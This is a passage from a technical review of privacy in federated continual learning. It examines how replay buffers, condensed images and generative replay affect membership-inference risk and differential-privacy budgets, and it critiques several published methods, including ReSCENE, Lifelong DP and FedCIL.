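Doubling the number of steps halves this bound. The factor $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ is large for outliers, so a patient with an unusual scan gets the same protection only after more steps.

Forgetting an individual record is different from the loss of accuracy that replay is meant to prevent. A model can get worse at recognising tuberculosis and still contain detectable traces of one patient, or it can recognise the disease well without retaining anything specific to that patient.

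In the experiments, the attacker had only the final model, whereas a federation sends every intermediate model to its clients. A client that saved the global model from year 1 can attack it in year 8, even after the current model has forgotten the records. Forgetting therefore protects a patient only against people who first get access to the model later, such as a new member of the federation.

### Replay restarts the clock

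Replay removes even that protection from the exemplars. A client that draws 64 of its 2,000 exemplars at each step uses each one about every 31 steps, or 320 times in 10,000 steps. Jagielski and colleagues did not test replay, but they recommend training sets large enough that an example goes unused for thousands of steps before the model is released. A buffer does the opposite for the records in it, though the model can still forget the others. If a hospital keeps 25 of every 500 scans, the additional risk falls on 5% of its patients.

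Replay might also protect against membership inference, because a network that trains on more data tends to overfit less, and the attack relies on overfitting. *Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification* (Milani, 2026) compared membership inference with and without replay. The model identified people from the way they walk, as recorded by phone sensors, and learned to recognise about 30 new people in each of four tasks. The attack compared the model's confidence with a threshold. The table gives the attack's AUC after the fourth task, as a percentage. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so guessing gives 50.

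| Share of old data replayed | Task 1 records | Task 2 records | Task 3 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 57.8 | 53.9 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| 30% | 54.7 | 57.4 | 52.2 |

Replaying 30% of the data made the attack slightly weaker on all three tasks, but replaying 10% made it stronger on task 2. Milani first writes that replay compromises robustness to these attacks and then that it mitigates them. The figures for task 1 without replay are also inconsistent. Milani reports an AUC of 57% and an equal error rate of 21.2%, which means the attack could misclassify only 21.2% of members and 21.2% of non-members. An attack with that error rate would have an AUC of at least 62%.

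Even if correct, these figures would not settle the main concern, because they average over all the records of a task. With 10% replay, nine in ten of those records may not have been replayed, and including them in the average could hide a large increase in risk for the rest. A better test would compare replayed and unreplayed records from the same task. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) reports strong resistance to membership inference on three datasets, but its method uses generative prototypes instead of stored records.

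### Does the buffer select the most exposed records?

A record's privacy risk depends on how much the model memorises it. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) measure memorisation with a standard score, which is the probability that a model classifies a record correctly when the record is in the training set minus the probability when it isn't. A typical pneumonia scan scores near zero because a model can learn to classify it from other scans. A mislabelled or very unusual scan may score close to one. Calculating the score requires training many networks on random halves of the data, so they computed it in advance for ordinary rather than continual training.

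They then trained a network on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 500 images. Accuracy on the highly memorised images started near 100% and dropped sharply within two tasks, but it stayed high when the network could replay all the old data.

This seems to contradict Jagielski and colleagues, who found that models forget difficult examples more slowly, but the two groups measured different things. Suppose a model that never saw an odd scan gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.01. Training on the scan raises this to 0.99, and later tasks lower it to 0.10. The model now misclassifies the scan, but the probability is still ten times what it would be without training on the scan, which may reveal that the patient's data was used.

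To test which images are worth keeping, Kozal and colleagues replaced the memorisation score with a measure that takes less compute: the training step after which the network always classified an image correctly. A later step suggests that the network memorised the image. With 500 exemplars on CIFAR-100, keeping the least memorised images gave a final accuracy of 25.9%, compared with 22.1% for reservoir sampling and 17.3% for keeping the most memorised. The same order held when they added the selection rule to a version of DER, with 38.3% for the least memorised and 28.3% for the most.

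So a small buffer chosen this way would mostly avoid the most exposed records, which would help both privacy and accuracy. This is less true of larger buffers. With 20,000 exemplars, reserving a tenth of the space for highly memorised images raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. Kozal and colleagues ran no privacy attacks in these comparisons, and replaying even a typical image hundreds of times could make a network memorise it.

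Herding picks images that together match the class average, which tends to favour typical ones. Other selection rules may be worse for privacy. Re-Fed keeps the records with the largest gradients, which are often the difficult ones. The leverage scores in FedCBDR are highest for records whose features no other record shares, so a patient with a rare form of a disease is especially likely to be stored in the buffer.

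### Adding up the privacy cost

Differential privacy limits all such attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but replay uses up the guarantee. Suppose training on task $t$ uses data $D_t$, satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and releases a model $\theta_t$. The probability of the whole sequence of models is

$$\Pr[\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T] = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[\theta_t \mid \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{t-1}, D_t].$$

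If a record appears only in $D_1$, removing it changes only the first factor, multiplying or dividing it by at most $e^1$. Later models still depend on the record through $\theta_1$, but this adds no privacy loss, so the record's total stays at $\varepsilon = 1$ however many tasks follow.

If the record also goes into the buffer and the client replays it in the next nine tasks, it affects all ten factors. Each can change by a factor of up to $e^1$, so the product can change by up to $e^{10}$. This is basic composition, in which the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. An observer who wrongly says "present" for 1% of absent patients can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those present after the first task, 20% after the third and 99.3% after the fifth. Real attacks may detect far fewer. More precise accounting can give a lower total, particularly when training consists of many steps that each add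 a small privacy loss, but every further use of the record adds to it.

Privacy loss stops growing if the client adds noise once and stores only the noisy result. Under the post-processing property of differential privacy, any computation that uses only a private output, without going back to the original data, keeps the same privacy guarantee. Training on that output in ten tasks therefore causes no more privacy loss than training on it once. Private condensed images, private generators and prototypes with added noise all rely on this property.

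### Differentially private A-GEM

Desai, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning with Differential Privacy*, made a private version of A-GEM, which keeps each new gradient from conflicting with the gradient on stored examples. They cap the length of both gradients, which limits the influence of any record, and add Gaussian noise in proportion to the cap. In the simplest version, every old task supplies a noisy gradient during every later task. If the first training on task $i$ costs $\varepsilon_i$ and each later task costs $\varepsilon_i'$ for the stored examples, then after $T$ tasks the total for task $i$ is

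$$\varepsilon_i(T) = \varepsilon_i + (T - i)\,\varepsilon_i'.$$

If both privacy losses are 1, the total for the first of ten tasks is 10. Desai and colleagues exclude stored examples from ordinary training on their own task, so strictly each record incurs either the 1 from that training or the 9 from replay, not both.

To save budget, their main algorithm takes the stored gradient from only one old task at each step, chosen at random. They state that the cost of task $i$ then stays at $\varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_i'$ however many tasks follow. Their proof doesn't account for the same block of examples coming up again in later tasks. Over ten tasks, the first block supplies all the stored gradients in task 2, half of them in task 3, a third in task 4 and so on, for an expected total of

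$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 2.8$$

tasks' worth. That is much better than 9, but it keeps growing.

The noise reduced average accuracy after 17 tasks of recognising digits with scrambled pixels, from 79.3% for ordinary A-GEM to 47.5% for the private version with $\varepsilon_i = 0.85$ and $\varepsilon_i' = 1.47$. On CIFAR-100 with $\varepsilon_i = 1$, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 31.9%. Strangely, a looser budget for new tasks increased forgetting on the digits, from 0.40 at $\varepsilon_i = 0.85$ to 0.80 at 1.30. The noise scale was the same throughout, so the larger budgets probably reflect more training on new data rather than less noise.

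### Lifelong DP and its fixed budget

In *Lifelong DP*, some of the same researchers (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a guarantee with a single value of $\varepsilon$ for any number of tasks. They add noise to the inputs and hidden layers before training starts, divide each task's data into fixed batches that don't overlap, and put one noisy batch per task into the buffer. Later tasks use only the noisy batches, so by post-processing they should add nothing to the privacy budget.

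That argument holds only if the noisy batches are private, and the published algorithm doesn't make them private. It draws one noise vector, divides it by the size of the dataset, and adds the result to every record. If two records have the values 0.5 and 0.9 and the scaled noise is 0.3, the buffer holds 0.8 and 1.2. Anyone who sees the buffer and knows the first record can subtract to find the noise, and then recover every other record. Differential privacy has to hold even against an observer who knows all the records but one. Adding separate noise to each record would repair the argument but damage the data more.

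Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, likewise classify the buffers in both methods as not differentially private. They also object to Desai and colleagues' definition of neighbouring datasets because it pools all tasks and so does not identify which task a changed record belongs to.

Lai and colleagues tested their method on three months of phone-sensor data from 116 people, treating each sampling rate as a separate task. With ε = 0.2, its average forgetting was 0.113, compared with 0.127 for A-GEM without noise. On a version of CIFAR-10 with scrambled pixels, the figures were 0.033 and 0.133. A private model is unlikely to forget less than the same kind of model without noise, so the low figures may mean that it learned less initially.

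Tobaben and colleagues' own methods keep no replay buffer. They start from a large image model pre-trained on public data and use each private record in only one task. At both ε = 1 and ε = 8, these methods were more accurate than an improved version of Desai and colleagues' algorithm built on the same pre-trained model. Private replay may therefore not be worthwhile when a good public model exists.

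### The list of classes as a leak

A classifier's class names can disclose a record even if its weights are perfectly private. In Tobaben and colleagues' example, a medical dataset contains only the labels "Healthy" and "Type 1" until one more patient adds "Type 2". Anyone who sees "Type 2" among the model's possible answers knows that the patient was in the data. The researchers proved that a system cannot satisfy differential privacy for any ε and any δ below 1 if it takes its list of classes directly from private data.

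This problem does not show up in benchmarks like CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes everyone knows in advance. In a hospital federation, the class list grows when a new disease appears, and the new class may at first contain only one patient.

One solution is to release a class name only if the number of records in the class plus some random noise exceeds a threshold. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the threshold is 16, and the system drops a class with fewer than 13 records at least 99% of the time. A hospital with a dozen cases of a new virus would almost certainly have to wait before the model could learn to name it. This method also uses part of the privacy budget, but less than a tenth of it was enough in tests with large classes.

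The other solution is to fix the list without looking at the data, for example by using every disease in an international classification, although this leaves out diseases that haven't been named yet. Many of the model's classes then have no examples, but this did little harm. A list with 1,000 times as many labels as the dataset needed worked about as well as one with ten times as many.

### Protecting one record or one client

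All these calculations are for a single record, but a person can have many. If a patient has a new scan in each of ten tasks, the patient's total privacy loss can reach 10 even without replay. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which users keep contributing updates and the server publishes each new model. Its guarantee covers the whole sequence of models and hides whether any one contribution took place. For someone who contributes $k$ times, ε becomes $k\varepsilon$ and δ grows even faster. With ε = 0.5 and ten contributions, ε reaches 5 and δ is about 227 times larger.

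A federation can instead protect each client as a whole by capping the length of the client's entire update and adding enough noise to hide whether the client took part. The privacy loss then depends on how many rounds the client joins, not on which records it trains on, so replaying an exemplar in a round the client would have joined anyway does not increase the loss.

Hiding a client's entire contribution suits phones better than hospitals. For the same cap and the same noise on the sum, the noise in the average is a thousand times larger with ten clients than with 10,000. A keyboard app with many users can therefore hide each owner's entire contribution. Ten hospitals usually can't tolerate that much noise, and they don't need to conceal that they take part. They would protect individual patients instead, and would have to count every replay of a patient's record.

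## Condensed images in place of real ones

Each replay of a real scan adds to its privacy loss, but a hospital can make a sufficiently noisy substitute once and replay it without further loss. One candidate is condensed images, which are synthetic images whose pixels a computer adjusts until a few can replace many real ones in training. Clients can keep them in place of exemplars or send them to the server.

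### Matching average features

A simple way to make condensed images is distribution matching, from Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*. For each class, with real images $T$ and a small condensed set $S$, the method solves

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\Big\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\psi_\theta(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\psi_\theta(s) \Big\|^2,$$

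where $\psi_\theta(x)$ is the feature vector that a network with random weights $\theta$ computes from image $x$. At each step, the computer draws a new random network, compares the average features of some real images with those of the condensed ones, and changes the condensed pixels to bring the two averages closer. It never trains the network. Zhao and Bilen repeat this 20,000 times on CIFAR-10, so the averages have to agree under thousands of different networks. Random networks are good enough for this because they tend to place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes.

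Herding also approximates the class average, but only by choosing among existing images. In the earlier example with features 1, 4, 7 and 12, the average was 6 and the two images herding selected averaged 5.5. Condensation could start from 4 and 12, which average 8, and lower both by 2. The results, 2 and 10, average exactly 6. If the features are a linear function of the pixels, every condensed image changes by the same amount, as in this example. With ordinary networks, the images change in different ways and can gain details from real images outside the starting set.

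An earlier method that matched training gradients needed 15 hours on a graphics processor to make 500 images for CIFAR-10. Distribution matching is about 45 times faster and takes 20 minutes.

### Condensed exemplars on each client

*Exemplar-condensed Federated Class-incremental Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECoral, which keeps the condensed images on the clients. It makes them mainly by gradient matching, supplemented by feature matching, and also uses a small generative model that the clients share. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, each client could store 100 images, or one per class by the end of training.

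With ten tasks and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, plain replay of real images reached a final accuracy of 18.7% and a federated iCaRL reached 21.8%. Condensation and a better division of the memory raised plain replay's accuracy to 24.1%, and distillation from the old model raised it to 28.0%. The advantage didn't carry over to harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, iCaRL finished at 22.8% and ECoral at 20.9%. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, iCaRL finished at 23.5% and ECoral at 21.7%. An experiment with 50 tasks is hard to interpret because the paper gives ECoral's accuracy as 32.4% in one place and its average accuracy as 91.0% in another.

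Sun and colleagues call ECoral friendly to user privacy because people cannot make out what the condensed exemplars show. They tested no attacks and gave no formal guarantee. European regulators treat information as personal even when only a machine can read it, so exemplars that people cannot recognize may still be personal data. ECoral does help with retention, because a client needs real exemplars only for the current task and can delete them afterwards. But each client's buffer is still local, so a clinic that has never treated tuberculosis has no images of it to condense.

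### Uploading images instead of model updates

In *FedDM* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2022), clients send condensed images to the server in place of model updates, and the server trains the global model on them. An update shows only where one client's training moved the weights. With the images, the server can approximate the loss for any weights near the current ones and combine all clients' data in one training run.

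The images approximate the real data well only near the current weights, so FedDM's clients make new ones in every round and the server discards the old ones. This works if the classes never change. ReSCENE, from Kang, Tu and Lee (2026), in *Server-Side Surrogate Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, keeps the images and replays them:

1. The server sends the global model to some of the clients, ten out of 20 in most experiments.
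2. For each class it holds, a client picks ten of its real images as a starting point. It adjusts them over 25 steps until their average features and average class scores match those of all its images of that class. It computes both with slightly perturbed copies of the global model, which it doesn't train.
3. The client uploads the condensed images with their labels.
4. The server adds them to a pool for the current task and trains the global model on this pool together with the buffers from earlier tasks, making 100 passes in each round.
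5. After 20 rounds the task ends, and the server reduces the pool to at most 1,000 images per class, which it keeps for all later tasks.

Clients store nothing from earlier tasks. If the only hospital with tuberculosis patients leaves the federation, the server still has that hospital's condensed scans and replays them in every round. The skew of local buffers therefore matters much less.

The last step uses temporal herding. Later images in a task tend to match the real data better because clients made them with a better model. The server averages the features of the images from the last 15 of the 20 rounds, then chooses images from the whole pool whose average features are close to that average. An early image can still enter the buffer if it brings the two averages closer.

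Kang and colleagues prove that a buffer of $B$ images chosen this way is closer to the true class average than the whole pool if

$$A_P - A_W > 2\nu + \frac{\Delta_W}{\sqrt{B}}.$$

$A_P$ and $A_W$ are the average errors due to out-of-date models in the whole pool and in the recent rounds, $\nu$ bounds the other variation between rounds, and $\Delta_W$ is the largest distance from any image to the target. With 1,000 images the last term is at most 0.063. The proof assumes that the out-of-date errors all point in the same direction. The evidence that the condition holds in practice is indirect. Early images lie further from the real data, and the smaller buffer sometimes gives better accuracy.

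### What keeping the images contributes

Kang and colleagues compared ReSCENE with FedDM and with FedAF, a similar method that also discards earlier uploads. These are final accuracies in per cent at β = 0.1:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedDM | 15.7 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| FedAF | 16.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| ReSCENE | 61.8 | 44.9 | 23.8 |

On CIFAR-10, FedDM correctly classified 78.5% of the images from the last task and none from the other four. ReSCENE scored 75.3% on the first task and 74.8% on the last, with a low of 36.2% on the second. Unlike FedDM, ReSCENE also corrects for unequal numbers of images per class. Removing those corrections lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points in a test at β = 0.5, so replay of the stored images accounts for nearly all the difference.

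The choice of images matters less. With 1,000 images per class on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.5, the results were:

| Images kept | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Earliest | 64.8 |
| Random | 65.3 |
| Latest | 66.6 |
| Herding towards the average of all rounds | 66.7 |
| Temporal herding | 68.0 |

The last two differ by 1.3 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 1.1 points across ReSCENE's runs at β = 0.1. Keeping the whole pool gave 69.2%, slightly more than temporal herding. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, however, temporal herding beat the whole pool by 2.3 and 6.1 points. Halving the buffer to 500 images per class on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 6.9 points.

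ReSCENE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 68.0% to 72.1% in a larger federation of 100 clients, 70 of them taking part in each round, because the server received images from more clients. The server does far more computation than in federated averaging. Reducing its passes per round from 100 to 10 cuts this computation, but it lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5% at β = 0.1.

### A shared buffer with different contents

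ReSCENE returns to a buffer that clients fill and the server holds, but it stores condensed images instead of real ones. Whether the clients' data effectively stays local therefore depends on what the condensed images reveal about it.

The condensed images start from real ones by default, and Kang and colleagues say that no formal guarantee covers them. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) had already tested such images. (This is Tian Dong, not the Jiahua Dong who designed GLFC.) For distribution matching on CIFAR-10, with condensed images numbering 1% of the real ones, an attacker could tell starting images from other real images with about 82% of answers right. This is an advantage of 64.2%, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and an attack that is always right scores 100%. With linear features, each condensed image is its starting image plus one shift common to the whole set,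 and the paper's examples from CIFAR-10 hardly changed. ReSCENE makes only 25 adjustments, so its images may also stay close to the originals.

The problem is worse for small classes. A client with ten or fewer images of a class uploads as many condensed images as it has real ones. If it initializes the condensed images with all of its real ones, the two averages in the loss are already equal, so the loss is zero and condensation changes nothing. A hospital with three cases of a disease would then upload the three original scans. With 20 clients and β = 0.5, the usual way of splitting CIFAR-100 gives a client between one and ten images of a given class about 30% of the time.

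The buffer also grows large. For CIFAR-100 it ended with 98,087 images, nearly twice the 50,000 in the training set, because clients condense the same data again in every round. The average client has 25 images of a class. If it draws ten of them at random as starting points in each of ten rounds, any one image has only a $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$ chance of never being drawn.

Kang and colleagues argue that replay adds no privacy risk because the server only reuses what it already has. This holds for the server, but not necessarily for the other clients, which see only the global model. If the images used to train that model are close to real scans, repeated training on them can keep those scans detectable for years. The labels also reveal to the server which hospital has seen which disease.

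Erasing a patient's data from the condensed images is also difficult. The hospital would have to record which uploaded images started from the patient's scan, and its other condensed images were made to match averages that the scan influenced. If the hospital has since deleted its other old scans, it can't make replacements free of that influence.

### The dispute over "privacy for free"

Dong and colleagues accepted that starting from real images is unsafe, but argued that condensation protects privacy if the images start from random noise. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. On CIFAR-10, with condensed images again numbering 1% of the real ones, the attack's advantage was 1.1% ± 1.2% against a network trained on the condensed images and 92.8% against one trained on randomly chosen real images. Dong and colleagues also offered a proof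 that removing one of $n$ real images changes the distribution of the trained weights by an amount of order $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of condensed images.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Dong and colleagues had tested the attack against the condensed images on the whole dataset, but against the random selection only on the selected images and an equal number of others. On the whole dataset, the attack's advantage against the random selection was 1.6%, out of a possible 2%, because almost none of the real images had been used in training. By this measure, condensation protected privacy no better than training on a random 1% of the data.

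The protection also came with lower accuracy. The network trained on condensed images reached 59%, while the best networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 exceed 96%. Two earlier systems with differentially private training had reached 64% and 66% at ε = 2, with a measured advantage below 0.8%.

Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attack can look nearly useless on average over a whole dataset and still identify every member of a group that makes up a tenth of it. They built a worst case from two copies of CIFAR-10, one with a single image in the first class and the other with two. They condensed each copy many times, starting from noise, and trained networks on the results. An attacker could always tell which copy a network came from. A hospital with one or two cases of a new virus faces much the same risk.

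The proof has two weaknesses. First, it covers only linear features, for which condensation just shifts the starting images so that their average matches that of the real images. If the starting images are noise, the condensed images are noise around the class average, which is of little use for training. Second, the proof assumes that training picks its weights at random by a rule that is already differentially private when the loss is bounded, so much of the privacy to be proved is assumed.

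The reply removes the evidence that condensation itself protects typical records, but it doesn't show that images started from noise give those records away. Even if the original claim were right, it would provide little evidence that ReSCENE protects privacy. A bound of order $m/n$ is meaningless when condensed images outnumber real ones, and the membership attacks on condensation in both papers used only the trained network, while ReSCENE's server holds the condensed images. Dong and colleagues compared condensed faces with the most similar real ones and found shared outlines but not finer details such as the shape of the eyes. But those condensed faces had started from noise, while ReSCENE's images start from real ones by default.

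### Adding noise before the upload

Kang and colleagues also describe a private version. Each client starts from random noise and uses a freshly drawn random network at every step. It includes each real image $x_i$ in a step with probability 0.1, computes that image's contribution $g_i$ to the change in the condensed pixels, and shortens $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ if necessary. With $Q$ as the set of included images and $L$ a fixed constant, the client adjusts the pixels along

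$$\hat g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_{i\in Q} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\Big).$$

Clipping each contribution separately limits how much any one image can change the average. Xiong and colleagues had proposed a private version of FedDM, but their printed algorithm clips only the averaged gradient and then divides the noise by the batch size. One unusual image can change that average by far more than the noise can hide, so the algorithm as printed doesn't give the privacy guarantee.

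In the private version of ReSCENE, clients also upload condensed images for every class in the task, including classes missing from their own data, so the labels no longer reveal which diseases a hospital's patients have. The task's list of classes still has to be public.

A client uses the same real images in every round of a task, so the privacy loss grows from round to round. It stops growing when the task ends, since later replay uses only the noisy uploads. Kang and colleagues tested this with ten clients, five rounds per task, β = 0.5 and a small network. The values of ε are for δ = 10⁻⁵, and the accuracies are final ones in per cent:

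| Noise σ | ε per round | ε per task | CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.36 | 31.20 | 47.6 | 86.9 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 6.00 | 44.9 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 3.26 | 44.0 | 80.3 |

Only the last row gives a guarantee of much value. An observer who wrongly says "present" for 1% of absent images could detect at most 26% of the present ones at ε = 3.26, but more than 99% at ε = 6. The main experiments used 20 rounds per task, and a client that joined all 20 at the highest noise level would reach an ε of about 7. The guarantee also applies to a single image, not to all the images of a patient who has several.

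ReSCENE did better at every budget than the methods Kang and colleagues compared it with, but they give no noise-free result in the same set-up. The 68.0% in the main experiments came from a larger network, more clients and more rounds, so the accuracy lost to privacy is unknown.

The paper shows examples of the uploaded images at each noise level but doesn't measure how recognisable they are. Its settings suggest the images should look mostly like noise at σ = 5, because over 250 steps the added noise builds up to a standard deviation of about 3.2 in every pixel, compared with 1 in the random starting image. A network can probably still learn from these images because the server has up to 500 per class, and a faint pattern they share survives when the noise averages out.

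A rare disease has far fewer cases. If a hospital has only one, that scan is used in about one step in ten, and at σ = 5 the noise added in that step is nearly 900 times as long as the scan's largest possible contribution. The upload would hide the patient well, but the federation would learn almost nothing about the disease until hospitals had many more cases.

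## Generators trained on the clients' data

A generator is a network that turns random numbers into images. It can produce new images of an old class at any point in training, whereas a set of condensed images is fixed once a client has made it. A hospital could train a generator on its tuberculosis scans, delete the scans on schedule and replay generated scans from then on.

### Deep generative replay

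This approach comes from Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*. They combine a classifier with a GAN (generative adversarial network), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. When task $i$ arrives, the old data are gone, but the old generator $G_{i-1}$ and the old classifier's weights $\theta_{i-1}$ remain. Training has three steps:

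1. The old generator makes images of the earlier classes, and the old classifier labels them.
2. A new generator trains on these images mixed with the new task's real images, so that it covers every class so far.
3. A new classifier trains on the same mixture, with the loss

$$L(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\,\ell\big(S(x;\theta_i),\, y\big) + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\,\ell\big(S(x';\theta_i),\, S(x';\theta_{i-1})\big).$$

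Here $S(x;\theta)$ is the classifier's output and $r$ is the weight of the real data. The second term approximates the loss on the real old data. The approximation is accurate only if the old classifier labels the generated images correctly and those images resemble the real ones.

Shin and colleagues split the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each. Replaying generated images gave nearly the same accuracy as replaying real ones. Replaying random noise labelled by the old classifier didn't help. In the same test with photographs of house numbers, generative replay lost some accuracy, which they attribute to the method's heavy dependence on the generator's quality.

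### Copies of copies

Only the first generator is trained on real images of the first task's classes. By the tenth task, the generator learns those classes from images that the ninth generator made, and the ninth learned them from images that the eighth made.

Shin and colleagues tested a chain of this kind on MNIST. They trained a generator and a classifier on real digits, then trained four more pairs, each on the output of the pair before. The first classifier reached 98.81% accuracy and the fifth 98.56%. However, the chain was short, and handwritten digits are easy to imitate.

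Part of the error in such a chain is random. Suppose each generator learns only the mean and variance of one feature, from $n$ images that its predecessor made. The expected variance of those $n$ values around their own average is $1 - 1/n$ times the true variance, so after $k$ steps an expected fraction $(1-1/n)^k$ of the original variance remains. With ten images per step, 39% remains after nine steps, and the generated scans look more and more alike. With 1,000 images per step, 99% remains. Since a generator can make as many images as training needs, random error is easy to keep small.

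Generating more images cannot correct a generator's systematic error. If 2% of tuberculosis scans show a rare form of the disease, and each generator produces it 30% less often than its predecessor, then after nine steps that form's share is $0.02 \times 0.7^9 \approx 0.0008$, less than one scan in a thousand.

A system can avoid these chains by keeping each old generator unchanged and training a separate one for new data. Farquhar and Gal do this with one GAN per class. Storage then grows with the number of classes, but the images of old classes don't get worse.

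A generator can also be poor from the start. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) considers federations in which clients learn tasks in different orders and some classes have few labelled examples. If the model learns a class badly, the synthetic images of that class are bad too, and replaying them carries the errors into later tasks. The generator-based methods in its tests lost accuracy under these conditions even with a larger replay budget.

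### FedCIL puts a generator on every client

*Better Generative Replay for Continual Federated Learning* (Qi, Zhao and Li, 2023) brought generative replay to federated class-incremental learning with a system called FedCIL. (A different Qi led the work on FedCBDR.) Every client trains an ACGAN, a GAN whose discriminator classifies images as well as telling real ones from generated ones. The two tasks share all layers but the last.

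Simply averaging the clients' ACGANs makes training unstable, because each client starts a round by replacing its model with the merged one, which may be bad at the client's own classes. For example, if two hospitals are learning about the new virus and one about tuberculosis, the merged classifier tends to favour the virus. The gradient for a class's weight vector is the derivative of the classification loss with respect to that class's score, multiplied by the image's feature vector. If merging lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.05, the size of the derivative for that class grows from 0.1 to 0.95. The classification loss then dominates the loss that makes images realistic, and the generator deteriorates again in every round.

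FedCIL changes training on both the server and the clients. The server collects the clients' generators, uses them to produce equal numbers of images of each class, and trains the merged model on these images before sending it out. The generators produce the images before the server merges them, so merging can't degrade the images. On the clients, extra loss terms push the classifier to give similar outputs for images of the same class, whether the images are real or come from the client's old generator or the global one.

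Qi and colleagues used five clients, each learning five tasks of two randomly chosen classes. The results are final accuracies of the global model in per cent:

| Method | MNIST | Letters (26 classes) | Letters and digits (47 classes) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.3 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| Private GAN on each client, averaged classifiers | 97.5 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 37.9 |
| Averaged ACGANs | 97.1 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 38.3 |
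| FedCIL | 99.1 | 78.2 | 73.1 | 45.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from generative replay itself. The two changes add between 2 and 7 points to averaged ACGANs, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. On the letters, FedCIL reached 75.0% without the server's extra training and 73.91% ± 0.29 without the clients' extra loss terms. The second result is identical, including the standard deviation, to that of a baseline with neither change.

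The server's extra training also reduces privacy. It requires each client's generator separately, which rules out secure aggregation. A server that holds a hospital's generator can also produce any number of imitations of that hospital's scans. To protect privacy, Qi and colleagues rely on sending parameters instead of data, and they suggest adding a differentially private GAN where users want more protection.

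### Diffusion models that stay on the client

Diffusion models usually make better images than GANs and are easier to train. Each training step mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, and trains a network to predict the noise. The factor $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the step number $t$ rises. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

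*Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* (Mei, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes DCFL, in which each client trains its own diffusion model and sends only its classifier to the server. When the data change, the old diffusion model generates as many synthetic images as there are new real ones. The classifier and the diffusion model both train on the mixture, so the diffusion model learns partly from its own output.

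Mei and colleagues tested this with five pairs of classes, and all clients had the same pair at any time. Final accuracies were:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 19.8 | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| Averaging with ACGAN replay | 42.2 | 40.8 | 24.5 |
| FedCIL | 46.4 | 38.2 | 21.6 |
| DCFL | 94.7 | 72.5 | 38.1 |

FedCIL did far worse here than in its original experiments, partly because the clients in those experiments held different classes at the same time. Five clients each picked two of the ten digits, so about two thirds of the digits were being used for training at any moment. This helps explain why even plain averaging reached 72.3% on MNIST.

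Mei and colleagues credit DCFL's success to better images, which limit the error passed from one generator to the next, but their test had only four such steps. DCFL also has the main weakness of a local buffer, since a client's generator covers only the classes the client has seen.

### DDDR learns one embedding per class

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Driven Data Replay*, avoid training a generator at all. Their method, DDDR, uses a diffusion model that others have already trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. It normally makes images from a text prompt, which it first converts to vectors called embeddings. DDDR keeps the model's weights frozen and looks for a new embedding $v$ for each class, which acts like an invented word in the prompt "a photo of …". Each client minimises

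$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\,\Big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t,\; [c(p);\,v]\big)\Big\|^2,$$

where $z$ is a compressed version of one of its images of the class, $c(p)$ is the embedding of the fixed part of the prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the frozen network. The server averages the clients' embeddings, and after ten rounds it has one for each class.

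Clients then train the classifier on new real images and on generated images of both old and new classes. A clinic without tuberculosis patients therefore gets tuberculosis images even during the task that introduces the disease. Because generated images differ in style from real ones, for instance by showing houses in daylight more often, a loss term brings the features of real and generated images of the same class closer together.

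With five clients and β = 0.5, the final accuracies were:

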